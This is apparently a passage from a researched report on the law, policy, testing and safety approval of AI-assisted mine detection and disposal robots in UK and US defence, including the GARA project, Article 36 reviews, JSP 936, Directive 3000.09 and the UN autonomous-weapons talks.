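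A person who copied the coordinates by hand would have passed on the same mistake. Comparing the coordinates with the company's known position could have exposed it. NATO recommends this kind of check on whether incoming data makes sense for the receiving system and the current operation, but warns that the system may not have enough information to do it.

Differences in how systems interpret data can have the same effect. NATO's example is "target elevation", which one system may treat as height above sea level and another as an angle. Two mapping systems that use different coordinate references could show the same mine in different places. If the marked position is several metres off, a robot may examine the wrong object while a convoy drives over the mine.

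The risk also changes when someone connects existing systems in a new way. According to NATO, safety stays "local" when systems share only advisory information, meaning each one remains responsible for its own actions. Safety is hardest to manage when one system can use a network to order another to fire.

NATO describes how a battlefield information system came to be connected to weapons. Commanders first used it to see where forces were, then to request artillery fire. Suppliers later linked it directly to the systems that control the guns. If those systems process the requests automatically, the information system becomes safety critical.

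A mine map could develop in the same way. At first, people use the map to decide where to send a robot. Later, a contractor adds a feature that lets the robot read the coordinates itself. Nobody has changed the detector, but its mistakes now directly affect where the robot goes. A requirement for separation therefore has to cover later connections as well as the original design.

### The robot trial announced in February 2025

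Dstl has also tested robots that combine autonomous functions with a disposal munition. On 5 February 2025, the Ministry of Defence announced a four-day trial in a release that ASDNews republished as *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation*. Robots, including robot dogs, opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs and inspected improvised explosive devices. They then fired disruptors at the devices to make them safe.

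The ministry did not say who triggered the disruptors. It used the word "autonomously" about the doors, and it isn't clear whether the word applies to anything else. ADS Advance's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots* (2025) adds comments from L3Harris, one of the companies involved, about military operators' feedback on its two-armed robot, but nothing about firing. MCL (2025), which worked on the trial with the robot dog's maker, Boston Dynamics, advertises both "autonomous navigation" and "remote operation".

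A person probably fired the disruptors. The ministry presented the robots as a way for bomb disposal operators to do more tasks remotely, and would probably have said so if it had let the robots fire by themselves. But no public account confirms this or explains whether the autonomous functions and the firing hardware shared a computer, a radio or a power supply.

When a robot that moves autonomously carries a disruptor, the disruptor's aim can change after the operator decides to fire, even if the firing circuit is separate and a person gives every firing order. If the robot shifts its feet to keep its balance, or its navigation software moves it a step, the disruptor may point at something else. A sensible rule would be to lock all autonomous movement before the operator arms the disruptor, and to cancel the arming if the robot moves. The US guide supports the general principle by recommending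 that designers prevent hazardous combinations of modes and that crews leave weapons unpowered until as late as possible.

Opening a door can also be dangerous, because someone may have attached a device to it. An autonomous function that opens doors could therefore set off an explosion even if it has no connection to the robot's disruptor. The operator would need to approve opening the door as well as firing the disruptor.

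The trial also included drones that used AI to look for threats and people, and the ministry said that such drones could monitor safety cordons. AI could then strongly influence the decision to fire without any technical link to the munition. For example, a team leader may fire because the drone has found nobody inside the cordon. If the software has missed a farmer under a tree, the farmer may die even though the firing hardware worked correctly and a person made the decision. Before a team relies on such a drone, testers need to measure how often it misses people who are lying down, standing under trees or walking at night.

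## Which laws and policies require a human decision?

No treaty in force expressly requires a person to decide before a machine destroys a mine. British policy requires human involvement that suits the task, and American policy requires "appropriate" human judgment over weapons. Both can allow a machine to act alone within limits that people have set. GARA's stricter condition comes from a minister's answer to Parliament. The other rules that apply to such a system depend largely on whether it is a weapon.

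### Is a machine that destroys mines a weapon?

The main treaties on the conduct of war do not define "weapon", so states use their own working definitions. Australia's has covered any "instrument of combat", offensive or defensive, used to destroy, injure, defeat or threaten. American military lawyers have used a broader one, covering any device intended to injure, damage, destroy or disable people or property. A disposal munition is meant to destroy a mine, which is property, so it easily fits the American definition. It fits the Australian one only in some of its uses, because it is not always an instrument of combat.

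The best argument against calling the machine a weapon is that its purpose is to protect people. An EOD team that blows up a shell in a farmer's field may be nowhere near an enemy. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets many of the rules for wars between states, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", so destroying a bomb left over from 1943 is plainly not an attack.

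A breach is different because engineers destroy the enemy's minefield so that an assault can go ahead. Some military lawyers read "means of warfare", which appears beside "weapon" in the same treaty, to include equipment that is not a weapon but directly adds to a force's ability to attack. On that reading, a robot that opens lanes under fire would need a legal review even if its only targets were mines, though the same robot might not need one for clearing a training area.

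The explosive charge on a disposal robot is weaker evidence that the robot is a weapon than it seems, because quarries use explosives too and nobody calls a quarry charge a weapon. But armies also use demolition charges against bridges, doors and vehicles, so an army may already stock the robot's charge as a weapon.

Disposal robots could also be used against people. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb disposal robot to carry an explosive charge to a gunman and killed him. An officer controlled the robot throughout, and nobody had designed it for that use. Lawyers generally judge equipment by its normal or expected use, though, because almost any vehicle could carry a bomb and every truck would otherwise need a weapon review. The possibility of misuse matters more if the machine can choose what to fire at. If a robot fires only when a person tells it to, the danger depends on that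 person's orders, but a robot that fires at whatever its software labels a mine could hit a parked motorcycle without anybody intending it.

The most workable approach is to review a system's parts separately as long as they are separate. Software that marks suspected mines for people to examine is not a weapon, but a disposal munition often is, or is close enough to one that a careful buyer would have it reviewed. If the software's output fires the munition, the two can only sensibly be reviewed together.

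### What a legal weapon review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

In Britain, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's think tank, carry out these reviews. They advise at several stages of a purchase so that the ministry does not end up with a weapon it cannot legally use. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether troops can aim it at a specific military target, and whether it would severely damage the environment. The duty also covers products bought off the shelf, which matters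 for a project that relies on commercial drones.

There is no public record of a weapon review for GARA. At its present stage it may not need a full one. How much a review would have to cover depends on what the AI is connected to:

| Arrangement | What a review would probably cover |
|---|---|
| An unarmed drone marks suspected mines on a map for people to check | Nothing, or a short note explaining why no review is needed |
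| A robot carries a disposal munition, and a person chooses the object and fires | The munition, if it is new or has a new use |
| A robot chooses the object and fires by itself | The whole system, including the AI |
| The survey software sends target positions straight to an armed system | The armed system and the software together |

The second row is closest to what Pollard described. The separation he promised would therefore simplify both the legal and the safety work, because lawyers could review the munition without judging a trained image model.

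In the third row, the lawyers would need to know how often the machine fires at the wrong thing. If a weapon cannot tell a mine from a gas cylinder, it may be impossible to aim at a specific military target. A model that did well on Italian images and badly on American ones, as several did in the SULAND test, might pass a review for one country and fail it for the other. Retraining would raise the question again. A December 2025 draft from the UN talks, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asked states to review any change that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A new model trained on new mines would very likely fit that description, though the draft is not binding.

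The fourth row is the hardest to police. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) considers networks in which one machine collects data, another analyses it and a third fires. The machines' roles can change from hour to hour. Sari warns that equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might then need an Article 36 review merely because it can feed information to an autonomous weapon. A mine-survey drone on an army's shared network could be in that position.

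Even a thorough review does not guarantee that a person decides. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using the weapon would be lawful, and a state could conclude that using an autonomous mine destroyer in an empty desert is lawful.

Other rules in the protocol come closer to requiring human judgment. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. These duties fall on people and cannot be transferred to a machine. States disagree about whether a commander can fulfil them before the machine sets off or must be able to check each target. For mines, the rules apply only when the detonation counts as an attack, so they would apply to breaching a minefield but hardly at all to peacetime clearance.

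### What British policy requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible*, covers all defence AI, so it applies whether or not a system counts as a weapon. It sets out five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle is the most relevant here because it requires the ministry to establish clearly which humans are responsible for an AI system and how they exercise control over it throughout its life.

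*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is the Ministry of Defence directive that puts the principles into practice. Its foreword names bomb disposal as a job where AI can reduce the risk to life, given "appropriate oversight". The directive covers object detection software for surveillance and reconnaissance, so it would apply to GARA's mine detector even if nobody connected the detector to a munition.

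The central standard is context-appropriate human involvement. Its form can vary with the system and its use, but it must achieve "meaningful human control" over what an autonomous system does and its effects. The Ministry of Defence deliberately does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. Whether a system complies depends on how it does its job, and the ministry expects that developers could make most ideas acceptable by changing the system's design or how people use it.

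Suppose an officer uses prior control, telling a robot to destroy every anti-tank mine of one type inside a fenced area within two hours, then watches from a distance with a stop button. A project team could argue that this arrangement satisfies the standard, especially if tests had shown that the robot rarely mistook other objects for that mine. However, the arrangement would break GARA's rule if the rule were read strictly.

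GARA's rule is stricter on these two decisions, but it is also narrower. Pollard's answer covered identification and neutralisation, while the standard in JSP 936 applies throughout the life of the system, which should include the choice of training images and of the alert threshold. A project could fully obey GARA's rule and still fall short of the general policy by leaving the threshold to a contractor.

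Two less prominent requirements would also help with mine maps. Anyone who makes a product with AI must clearly disclose this, so a driver should be able to see that the map was made with AI. Where AI advises an operator, the project should also identify other sources of information, to make clear how much the operator depends on the AI. For a mine detector, these might be the original images, a second sensor or reports from local people.

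In JSP 936, the ministry uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. A project that cannot meet even a compulsory requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk, and the cover note describes much of the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state". JSP 936 has an assessment and approval process to control such decisions, but the ministry can rewrite JSP 936 without asking Parliament because it is departmental policy.

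Three days after the GARA answer, the same minister gave a broader one. An MP had asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to run fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance. In *Armed Forces*, Pollard (2026) replied that the department does not compel companies outside their contracts and "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement.

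The UK statement is less definite than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It rules out autonomy without the right kind of human involvement, and the ministry judges which kind is right, so the robot in the fenced area could still be allowed. But the statement covers autonomous "capabilities" and not just weapons, so a contractor could not avoid it by arguing that a mine-destroying robot is only a tool.

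### What Directive 3000.09 covers

American policy does depend on whether a system counts as a weapon. The main document is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's latest update to January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue a new version and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

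In that text, the US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The department requires both to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the British standard, this requirement does not mean a person has to approve each shot.

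The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Mines are on this list as weapons. A buried mine goes off under a truck with no human decision, and without the exclusion somebody might argue that it was an autonomous weapon. Excluding mines therefore does not exempt a machine that hunts them.

The directive exempts a drone that only looks for mines, because it is unarmed. A robot with a disposal munition is a borderline case. If the Pentagon regards the munition as a tool, the robot is not a weapon system and the directive does not apply. If it regards the robot as armed, the robot's classification depends on who selects the mine. The robot would be semi-autonomous if it waited for an EOD technician to choose each object, and autonomous if it chose for itself. An autonomous robot would normally need approval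 from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive it.

Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects are exempt from this senior approval. "Non-kinetic" means that the effect does not come from blast or impact, as with some kinds of electronic attack. A future electromagnetic device like the one Dstl studied for GARA might be exempt if an American unit used it, but an explosive charge would not.

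Officials can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and an army stopped by a minefield could make a good case for a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA.

The clearest American rule against letting AI set off a disposal munition is still in the 2021 safety guide, which is not binding. The directive is binding within the Pentagon, but it may not apply to a disposal robot, and even if it did, it would not forbid autonomous firing.

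The update could change this. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July by the online law and policy journal Just Security, suggests that the present categories may not be precise enough for different kinds of target groups and new platforms. CSIS goes further and proposes treating all the software used from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that view, mine-survey software linked to an armed robot could come under the directive even though the survey drone carries no weapon.

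### Where the UN talks stand

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report with a "set of elements" for a possible future instrument. The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called this "a monumental result" at a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced large changes at the last minute.

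A change in how the GGE on LAWS describes lethal autonomous weapons bears directly on mines. Its December 2025 draft described such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The possibility of using a system only to damage or destroy objects, without killing anyone, did not take it out of scope if it fit the rest of the description. The September report describes a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", as EJIL: Talk! quotes it.

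This may not exclude machines that attack only objects, although it appears to. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair stated for the record before the report was adopted that coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered definitions based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

A robot that finds mines and blows them up with no person involved can kill anyone standing near the charge, and its software might choose something other than a mine, such as a car with someone in it. On the chair's reading, the robot could be a lethal autonomous weapon, even though its maker would say that it targets mines and its designers meant it to save lives. A government could reply that a bystander's death is an accident, not a way of engaging a target. The text does not settle this. Either way, the description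 would not cover a robot that cannot fire until a person decides, or an electromagnetic device too weak to hurt anybody.

The chair also explained that, under the description, people have determined the targets if they picked out a particular group in advance, such as one enemy formation. If they name only a category and leave the system to find the objects in it, the system can still count as autonomous. So an officer who sends a robot to destroy twelve mines that a technician has already identified has determined the targets. Telling the robot to destroy every mine of that model in the field is prior control, but the chair's explanation suggests that it would not be enough to keep the system out of scope.

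The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". These are objects such as tanks, which are military however they are being used. An enemy minefield should qualify, so mine destruction is one of the few uses of an autonomous weapon that even a fairly strict treaty might allow, provided the machine could tell mines from other objects.

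Other parts of the September text would have been more useful to someone buying a mine detector, but they were cut. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability but kept a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment.

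Governments disagree on what that statement means. Russia's delegate told the later meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the elements create no new obligations, and that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use.

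The review conference ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia, and activists also blamed the United States. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. These included 70 parties to the convention, a majority, but the decision required consensus.

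### Treaty duties to clear mines

Governments have binding duties to clear explosive hazards. Parties to the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention must destroy all anti-personnel mines in mined areas under their control within ten years of joining, though they can ask for more time. The Convention on Cluster Munitions sets a similar deadline for unexploded submunitions. Once fighting stops, two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require their parties to mark and clear ground they control that contains mines or other explosive remnants.

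All of these duties require a result. They do not specify who must identify a mine or whether software may help, so a state could meet them with a largely autonomous system if it worked. The deadlines may encourage governments to try one. But a state that relies on a detector and leaves a tenth of the mines in the ground has not met the duty to destroy "all" of them, even if its map shows the land as cleared.

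### Who answers for a wrong neutralisation?

Suppose the software labels a half-buried fuel tank as an unexploded bomb. The technician agrees, and the team leader destroys the tank. The resulting fire kills a man who nobody knew was in the next house.

Under international law, responsibility falls first on the state. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation if they break the rules. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not break the rules. If the detonation was part of peacetime clearance, the man's family would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of the country where he died, or of the country that sent the troops.

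A war crimes charge is very unlikely, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and nobody here meant to harm one. English law could treat the death as manslaughter if somebody was grossly negligent and there was a serious and obvious risk of death. A member of the British forces can also commit an offence by performing a duty negligently. The case against the technician and the team leader would depend heavily on what they could see and how long they had. A clear photograph of a fuel tank would count against them. If they saw only a red dot while a commander was demanding an open road, it would be fairer to scrutinise the commander and whoever designed the screen.

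The ministry may be liable for choices it made long before the operation. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims over soldiers who died in Iraq, some of them in a friendly fire incident between British tanks. The claimants argued that the ministry should have provided better training and better equipment to identify friendly vehicles. The court let the claims go ahead without deciding whether the ministry had been negligent. It held that the immunity for decisions in combat should not extend to all planning and procurement far from the battlefield. A ministry that bought a mine detector after testing it on only one kind of ground could face a similar argument.

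The supplier could also be liable for breach of contract or negligence, particularly if it knew that the model confused fuel tanks with bombs and did not disclose it. Proving this would require the test results, the version of the model in use that day, and the image that the technician saw.

Software cannot be held responsible for a mistake. The governments in Geneva readily agreed on this, and the December 2025 draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Requiring a person to approve each detonation makes it easier to find somebody to hold responsible, but it may be the wrong person. Whoever set the threshold or accepted the test results may have had more influence on the mistake than the team leader who gave the final order.

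## What testing comes before soldiers use such a system?

A careful project would test a mine detector first on stored images, then on a workbench, then in flights by engineers over inert replicas. Soldiers would then try it with replicas, and tests with live munitions would come last. British policy requires much of the evidence gathered along the way, but no public rule appears to fix this order for GARA, and each project sets its own pass mark.

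### Five steps, from stored images to live munitions

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, does not prescribe a single development sequence, because a process that suits office software may not suit a robot. Its requirements apply whichever sequence a team chooses. The order below is therefore good practice, although JSP 936 or other military rules make many of the checks compulsory.

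| Step | Compulsory | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Take legal advice, assess ethical risks, set performance targets, and keep training, test and verification images separate | Collect the verification images on different ground |
| Bench | Analyse how the AI could fail, and show that it behaves safely when conditions are outside its design | Use the same computer and screen that soldiers will use |
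| Engineers fly over replicas | Get permission to fly, and study how the field differs from the laboratory | Have an outsider place the replicas and keep their positions secret |
| Soldiers search for replicas | Train or supervise the soldiers, and follow the rules on research with human participants | Meet the detection target in engineers' flights first |
| Live munitions | Follow the explosives rules, and cover the AI's risks in the safety case | Record the AI's marks without relying on them |

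Tests on stored images are inexpensive, and a team can repeat them as often as it likes. The ministry distinguishes three sets of images. Developers use training images to teach the model and test images to decide when it has learned enough. A separate team then checks the trained model on verification images.

The sets must be separate, but they can come from the same field, because the ministry only recommends collecting verification images separately, "where possible". For a mine detector, this recommendation matters more than some of the compulsory rules. Baur's PFM-1 model was much less accurate on images that the team had withheld completely from training.

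A compulsory rule partly closes this gap by requiring verification across the AI's whole "operational design domain", meaning all the conditions it is supposed to work in, including difficult cases at the edges. But the project defines those conditions. If it chooses only short grass in dry weather, the system can pass with tests in a few British fields, and the army has no evidence that it works in a snow-covered stubble field in Ukraine. A broader definition would require tests with far more targets.

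In bench tests, engineers run recorded sensor data through the equipment that soldiers will use. A model that ran well on a laboratory computer may have to be shrunk to fit on a tablet, and the smaller version can give different scores. The ministry requires projects to analyse such differences and deal with them.

A project must also show what the AI does with inputs it was not designed for, such as pictures from a fogged lens. The safe response for a mine detector is to mark the ground as unsearched. During bench tests, testers should also cut the data link, freeze the display and look for hidden connections between the AI and the vehicle.

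Engineers use field flights to learn how wind, vibration and low sun affect the images, and to get the first realistic count of false alarms per hectare. GARA uses commercial drones. Under the ministry's rule for civilian robots and drones that contain AI, the project must identify how military use differs from the use the maker intended, then test the AI for any loss of performance.

Soldiers' results mean little until the equipment works for engineers. If a soldier overlooks a replica in an early trial, the cause could be the soldier, the screen, the model or a loose camera. But the ministry requires projects to involve users in development as well as testing, and a soldier can spot an unusable screen in an afternoon. A sensible compromise is to ask soldiers for comments from the start but measure their performance only once the equipment is stable.

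Testers need to compare that measurement with the results of an ordinary search. When AI replaces or assists an existing method, the project team must consider whether that method's performance targets are still acceptable. The ministry also lets the team argue that the AI carries no more risk than the method it replaces. An army can make this argument only if it knows how many mines its searchers find without AI.

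Tests with replicas leave some questions open, because real munitions rust, sink, break and get covered by plants. The first tests with live munitions should therefore take place where an EOD team is already about to search by its usual methods. The software can run alongside and save its marks for comparison with the team's own finds, so nobody's safety would depend on it.

Testing continues after soldiers receive the system. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) warns that a model that tested well can later drift and fail. The ministry requires users to monitor the AI's performance and whether conditions still match those it was designed for. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

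### Safety approval depends on the use

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a stated use, so it has to change from step to step. When engineers fly a drone over replicas on an empty training area, the main dangers are the propellers, the batteries and the drone falling. The argument hardly depends on the detector, because the software could miss every replica without hurting anyone. Once a driver relies on the map, the detection rate becomes the most important part of the argument.

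The Ministry of Defence requires projects to start assessing safety risks early, because large AI systems and their data may need evidence from the first stages of development. A project must identify the hazards the AI introduces, including faults in its training data, and report them to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. If a company supplies a model for a safety-related use, the ministry must require the company to show that it has suitable staff, processes and evidence.

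Drones also need permission to fly, which does not depend on how well they find mines. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, is concerned with whether a drone could hit people or other aircraft, and it expects more evidence for riskier flights.

Separate rules also cover explosives. In trials with replicas, the essential precaution is for a competent person to confirm that every item is inert before it is buried. For trials with live munitions, rules on storage, handling and safe distances apply. Strong radio signals can set off some electrically fired munitions, so the team should check a drone's radar and radio before flying it low over them.

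Army Regulation 385-10 requires the US Army's test command to issue a "safety release" before soldiers do any hands-on testing, training or maintenance with a system. The release applies to a particular event at a stated time and place, under stated conditions. It draws on earlier tests, inspections and safety analysis to describe the known hazards and set limits and precautions.

For a trial like GARA's, a release might allow soldiers to operate the drone over replicas when the wind is below a certain speed, but forbid them to use its map on a live range. If the trial moved to live munitions, the testers would need a new release.

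JSP 936 does not name an equivalent document, although a British trial may need similar approval under other safety rules. Pollard promised "testing and user trials" without saying which would come first. Under the American approach, testing would come first, because the release requires safety evidence that engineers must produce before soldiers handle the equipment.

A safety release, however, covers harm to the people in the test, not whether the detector works. A detector that missed half the replicas could properly receive a release for a trial on an empty field, because the trial is meant to find out how much it misses.

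### When legal advice begins

The Ministry of Defence requires a project to take legal advice at the very beginning and again at any relevant stage. This requirement covers research at every level of technical maturity and the units that run trials, so a project cannot wait until it has a buyer. But GARA began before the ministry published JSP 936 in November 2024. For older AI that is still in use or being adapted for a new purpose, the ministry asks only for compliance as far as possible, and the project must assess the risk of any requirement it cannot meet.

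The first legal questions about a survey drone will probably be ordinary ones, such as whether it may photograph people's homes and whether the ministry may use those images abroad. The Article 36 weapon review becomes important later, if someone plans to connect the software to a munition.

The ministry also recommends that contracts state clearly who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests, and consider what access the ministry will have to them. An army that buys only a finished model may be unable to retrain it for a new type of mine, or investigate why it missed a known type, without the supplier's help.

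The project must also analyse which tasks it gives to people and which to the AI in every mode of operation. Lawyers and safety engineers can both use it. For GARA, the analysis should show who sets the alert threshold.

### Who accepts the ethical risk?

Every AI project must also assess its ethical risks at the outset, and again if a change in its scope or outputs alters them. The Ministry of Defence uses "ethical risk" broadly enough to include physical injury, so a missed mine counts. Assessors combine the likelihood of each harm with its severity to give the project an overall rating, which determines who can approve it:

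| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior officials, or in exceptional cases ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

How senior the person approving the system must be depends on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended, which gives project teams a reason to be optimistic about their safeguards. For example, if a team lists human approval of the system's decisions as protection against missed mines, the assessed risk falls, perhaps from "major" to "moderate", and a less senior person can sign, even though human approval does almost nothing to prevent missed mines. Whoever signs should ask for evidence that each safeguard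 works against the particular harm it is supposed to prevent.

The ministry gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects", which broadly means physical force. Software that sets off a disposal munition would probably qualify, but a detector that only marks hazards on a map probably would not. The separation Pollard described could therefore also allow someone less senior to give approval. The ministry has not published a risk rating for GARA.

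JSP 936 has a second part, which contains guidance on how to make the assessment. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a set of online training cards produced with Dstl, this part is not public. Another card in the set, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes the method. A team first considers the ethical risks of the activity without AI. For mine clearance, these include sending soldiers to search on foot. It then looks in the ministry's library of past AI projects for similar cases, and carries out a triage with five questions:

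1. **What are you trying to achieve?** The team must say which human decisions the AI will replace, support or inform. For GARA, an honest answer would include the decision that a patch of ground needs no further look.
2. **Why are you using AI?** The team compares AI with the alternatives, such as a conventional search or a mine plough.
3. **Who might be affected, and how?** Besides the operators, this includes drivers who follow the map and farmers who return to the land later.
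4. **Where will people use it?** The answer covers the terrain, the type of mission, the time pressure and any other systems it will connect to. A quiet training area and a breach under fire would need different answers.
5. **How might it fail, and what would follow?** The team also considers how people might misuse the system, and what would happen if they did not use it at all.

The team can answer the questions over time, recording its answers in a log and adding evidence as the project goes on. It then identifies the people with a stake in the system and works through a one-page sheet for each of the ministry's five ethical principles. Each sheet lists the main requirements, further questions and links to the relevant policies.

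The fifth question makes the assessment fairer to AI than a list of dangers would be. Even a detector that misses a third of visible mines may save lives if the convoy would otherwise have driven down the same road unsearched. But if the commander would otherwise have waited for an EOD team, the same detector makes the journey more dangerous.

Urgency can change how a project handles these risks and who owns them, but it does not remove the need to consider them. *The UK's AI Principles* puts it bluntly: ["Doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage."]

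### Soldiers as research subjects

A user trial collects data about soldiers as well as the machine if it measures how many mines each operator misses, how tired they become or how readily they accept a wrong label. The Ministry of Defence requires such research, including tests and surveys, to comply with JSP 536, its separate policy on human participants. The trial should have ethics approval before the first soldier takes part.

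Consent is harder to obtain in an army than in a university. A soldier whose commander has volunteered the whole unit may not feel free to refuse, and may worry that a poor test score will affect a promotion. Researchers can reduce this pressure by asking for consent when no officers are present and by keeping individual scores from the chain of command. These steps also improve the data, because soldiers who fear a bad report have a reason to mark every doubtful stone as a possible explosive.

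The public accounts of the November 2025 trial do not mention research ethics approval. Press releases rarely mention such approval, so Dstl may well have had it.

### What the 2026 handbook adds

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance within the ministry, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help teams apply JSP 936. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook includes templates, checklists and a process map. The map shows which evidence a team needs at each stage and whom to approach about problems too serious for the team to handle.

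The most useful templates for documenting a mine detector are probably the "model card" and the "system card". A model card is a short record of what a model is for, how well it performs, and its risks and limits. For a detector like those in the SULAND test, it could record that all the training images showed grass and gravel in Italy. A system card covers the equipment around the model and the setting where people use it. It could include the drone's height, the alert threshold and whether the operator sees the original image.

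Both cards are meant to change as the system does. Whittaker stresses that the handbook treats assurance as a cycle, with repeated reviews of risks and benefits. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote, so teams had to rely mainly on JSP 936 itself for those subjects.

### A retrained model is a different model

Dstl says it can quickly retrain GARA's models to recognise new threats. Soldiers would want the update soon after an enemy starts using a new mine. But retraining changes the numbers inside the model that determine all its detections, so the retrained model differs from the one that passed the tests.

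An update that makes a model better at a new task can make it worse at an old one, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of new behaviour after an update, as well as regression tests, which check existing behaviour again.

Retraining can make a detector worse at finding one type of mine without lowering its overall score. Suppose a team tests a detector on ten types of mine, with 20 images of each, and it finds 19 of every type, or 190 out of 200 (95%). After retraining, it finds all 20 images of nine types but only ten of the last. The total is still 190, but the detector now misses half the images of one type. The team therefore has to compare results for each type, and ideally for each kind of ground as well.

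Regression tests on stored images can be quick. A computer that processes 50 image tiles a second can get through 100,000 in about half an hour. Measuring how well the model detects the new munition takes longer, because there may be only a few examples. Even a model that found all of ten separate examples could still be missing about one in four. If soldiers have recovered only one example, every photograph shows the same object, and no independent test is possible.

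One way to avoid this is to run the old and new models side by side and mark everything that either reports. The combined system still finds everything the old model would have found, so the update cannot add misses. However, it needs more computing and raises more false alarms. If each model raised 2.5 false alarms per hectare, the two together could raise up to five.

Version control is just as necessary. Every model needs a version number and a record of its training images, test results and threshold. The threshold belongs in the record because a retrained model may score the same mine differently. The ministry requires projects to keep all data that influences the AI's output under the same kind of control as the AI itself.

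Each map should also show which version of the system produced it. If a team discovers that version 14 misses a certain type of mine, it can identify the roads surveyed with that version and search them again. Without the version number, the team would have to treat all its recent maps as suspect.

Soldiers can lead the retraining, as in Dstl's Project ANVIL. This is attractive because the unit that finds a new munition has the photographs and knows the ground. But soldiers may mislabel some images, as researchers did in the first version of the SULAND data. An enemy who knew about the retraining could also leave altered munitions for them to photograph. If the same unit collects the images, trains the model and approves it, nobody independent has checked the result.

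Some limits would make updates in the field safer. Soldiers could be allowed to add a new type of munition but not to delete old training images. The equipment could block any model that fails the regression test, and it could return to the previous version after two weeks unless a central team had approved the new one. JSP 936 requires a process for keeping a model's behaviour acceptable when users intend to modify it, though it does not contain these limits. It also requires projects to involve users in testing after retraining, which gives operators a chance to learn what the new version tends to miss.

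### Too few people to do the checking

All these checks need people who understand both AI and its job. Each main part of the ministry, including the Army and Dstl, has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that their organisation has suitable rules, training and ways to report problems. These officers do not test or certify systems themselves. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises their statements on progress.

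The ministry says its work on responsible AI is at "a formative stage". Most of its organisations include AI in their strategy to some extent, and over half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority reported not yet using AI. Turning the general policy into instructions for particular uses "remains an ongoing task".

In their statements, the officers agree that the biggest challenge is a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Some technical experts support the officers in addition to their normal jobs. The Ministry of Defence says this has worked for selected projects, but that it will need more structured support as the use of AI grows.

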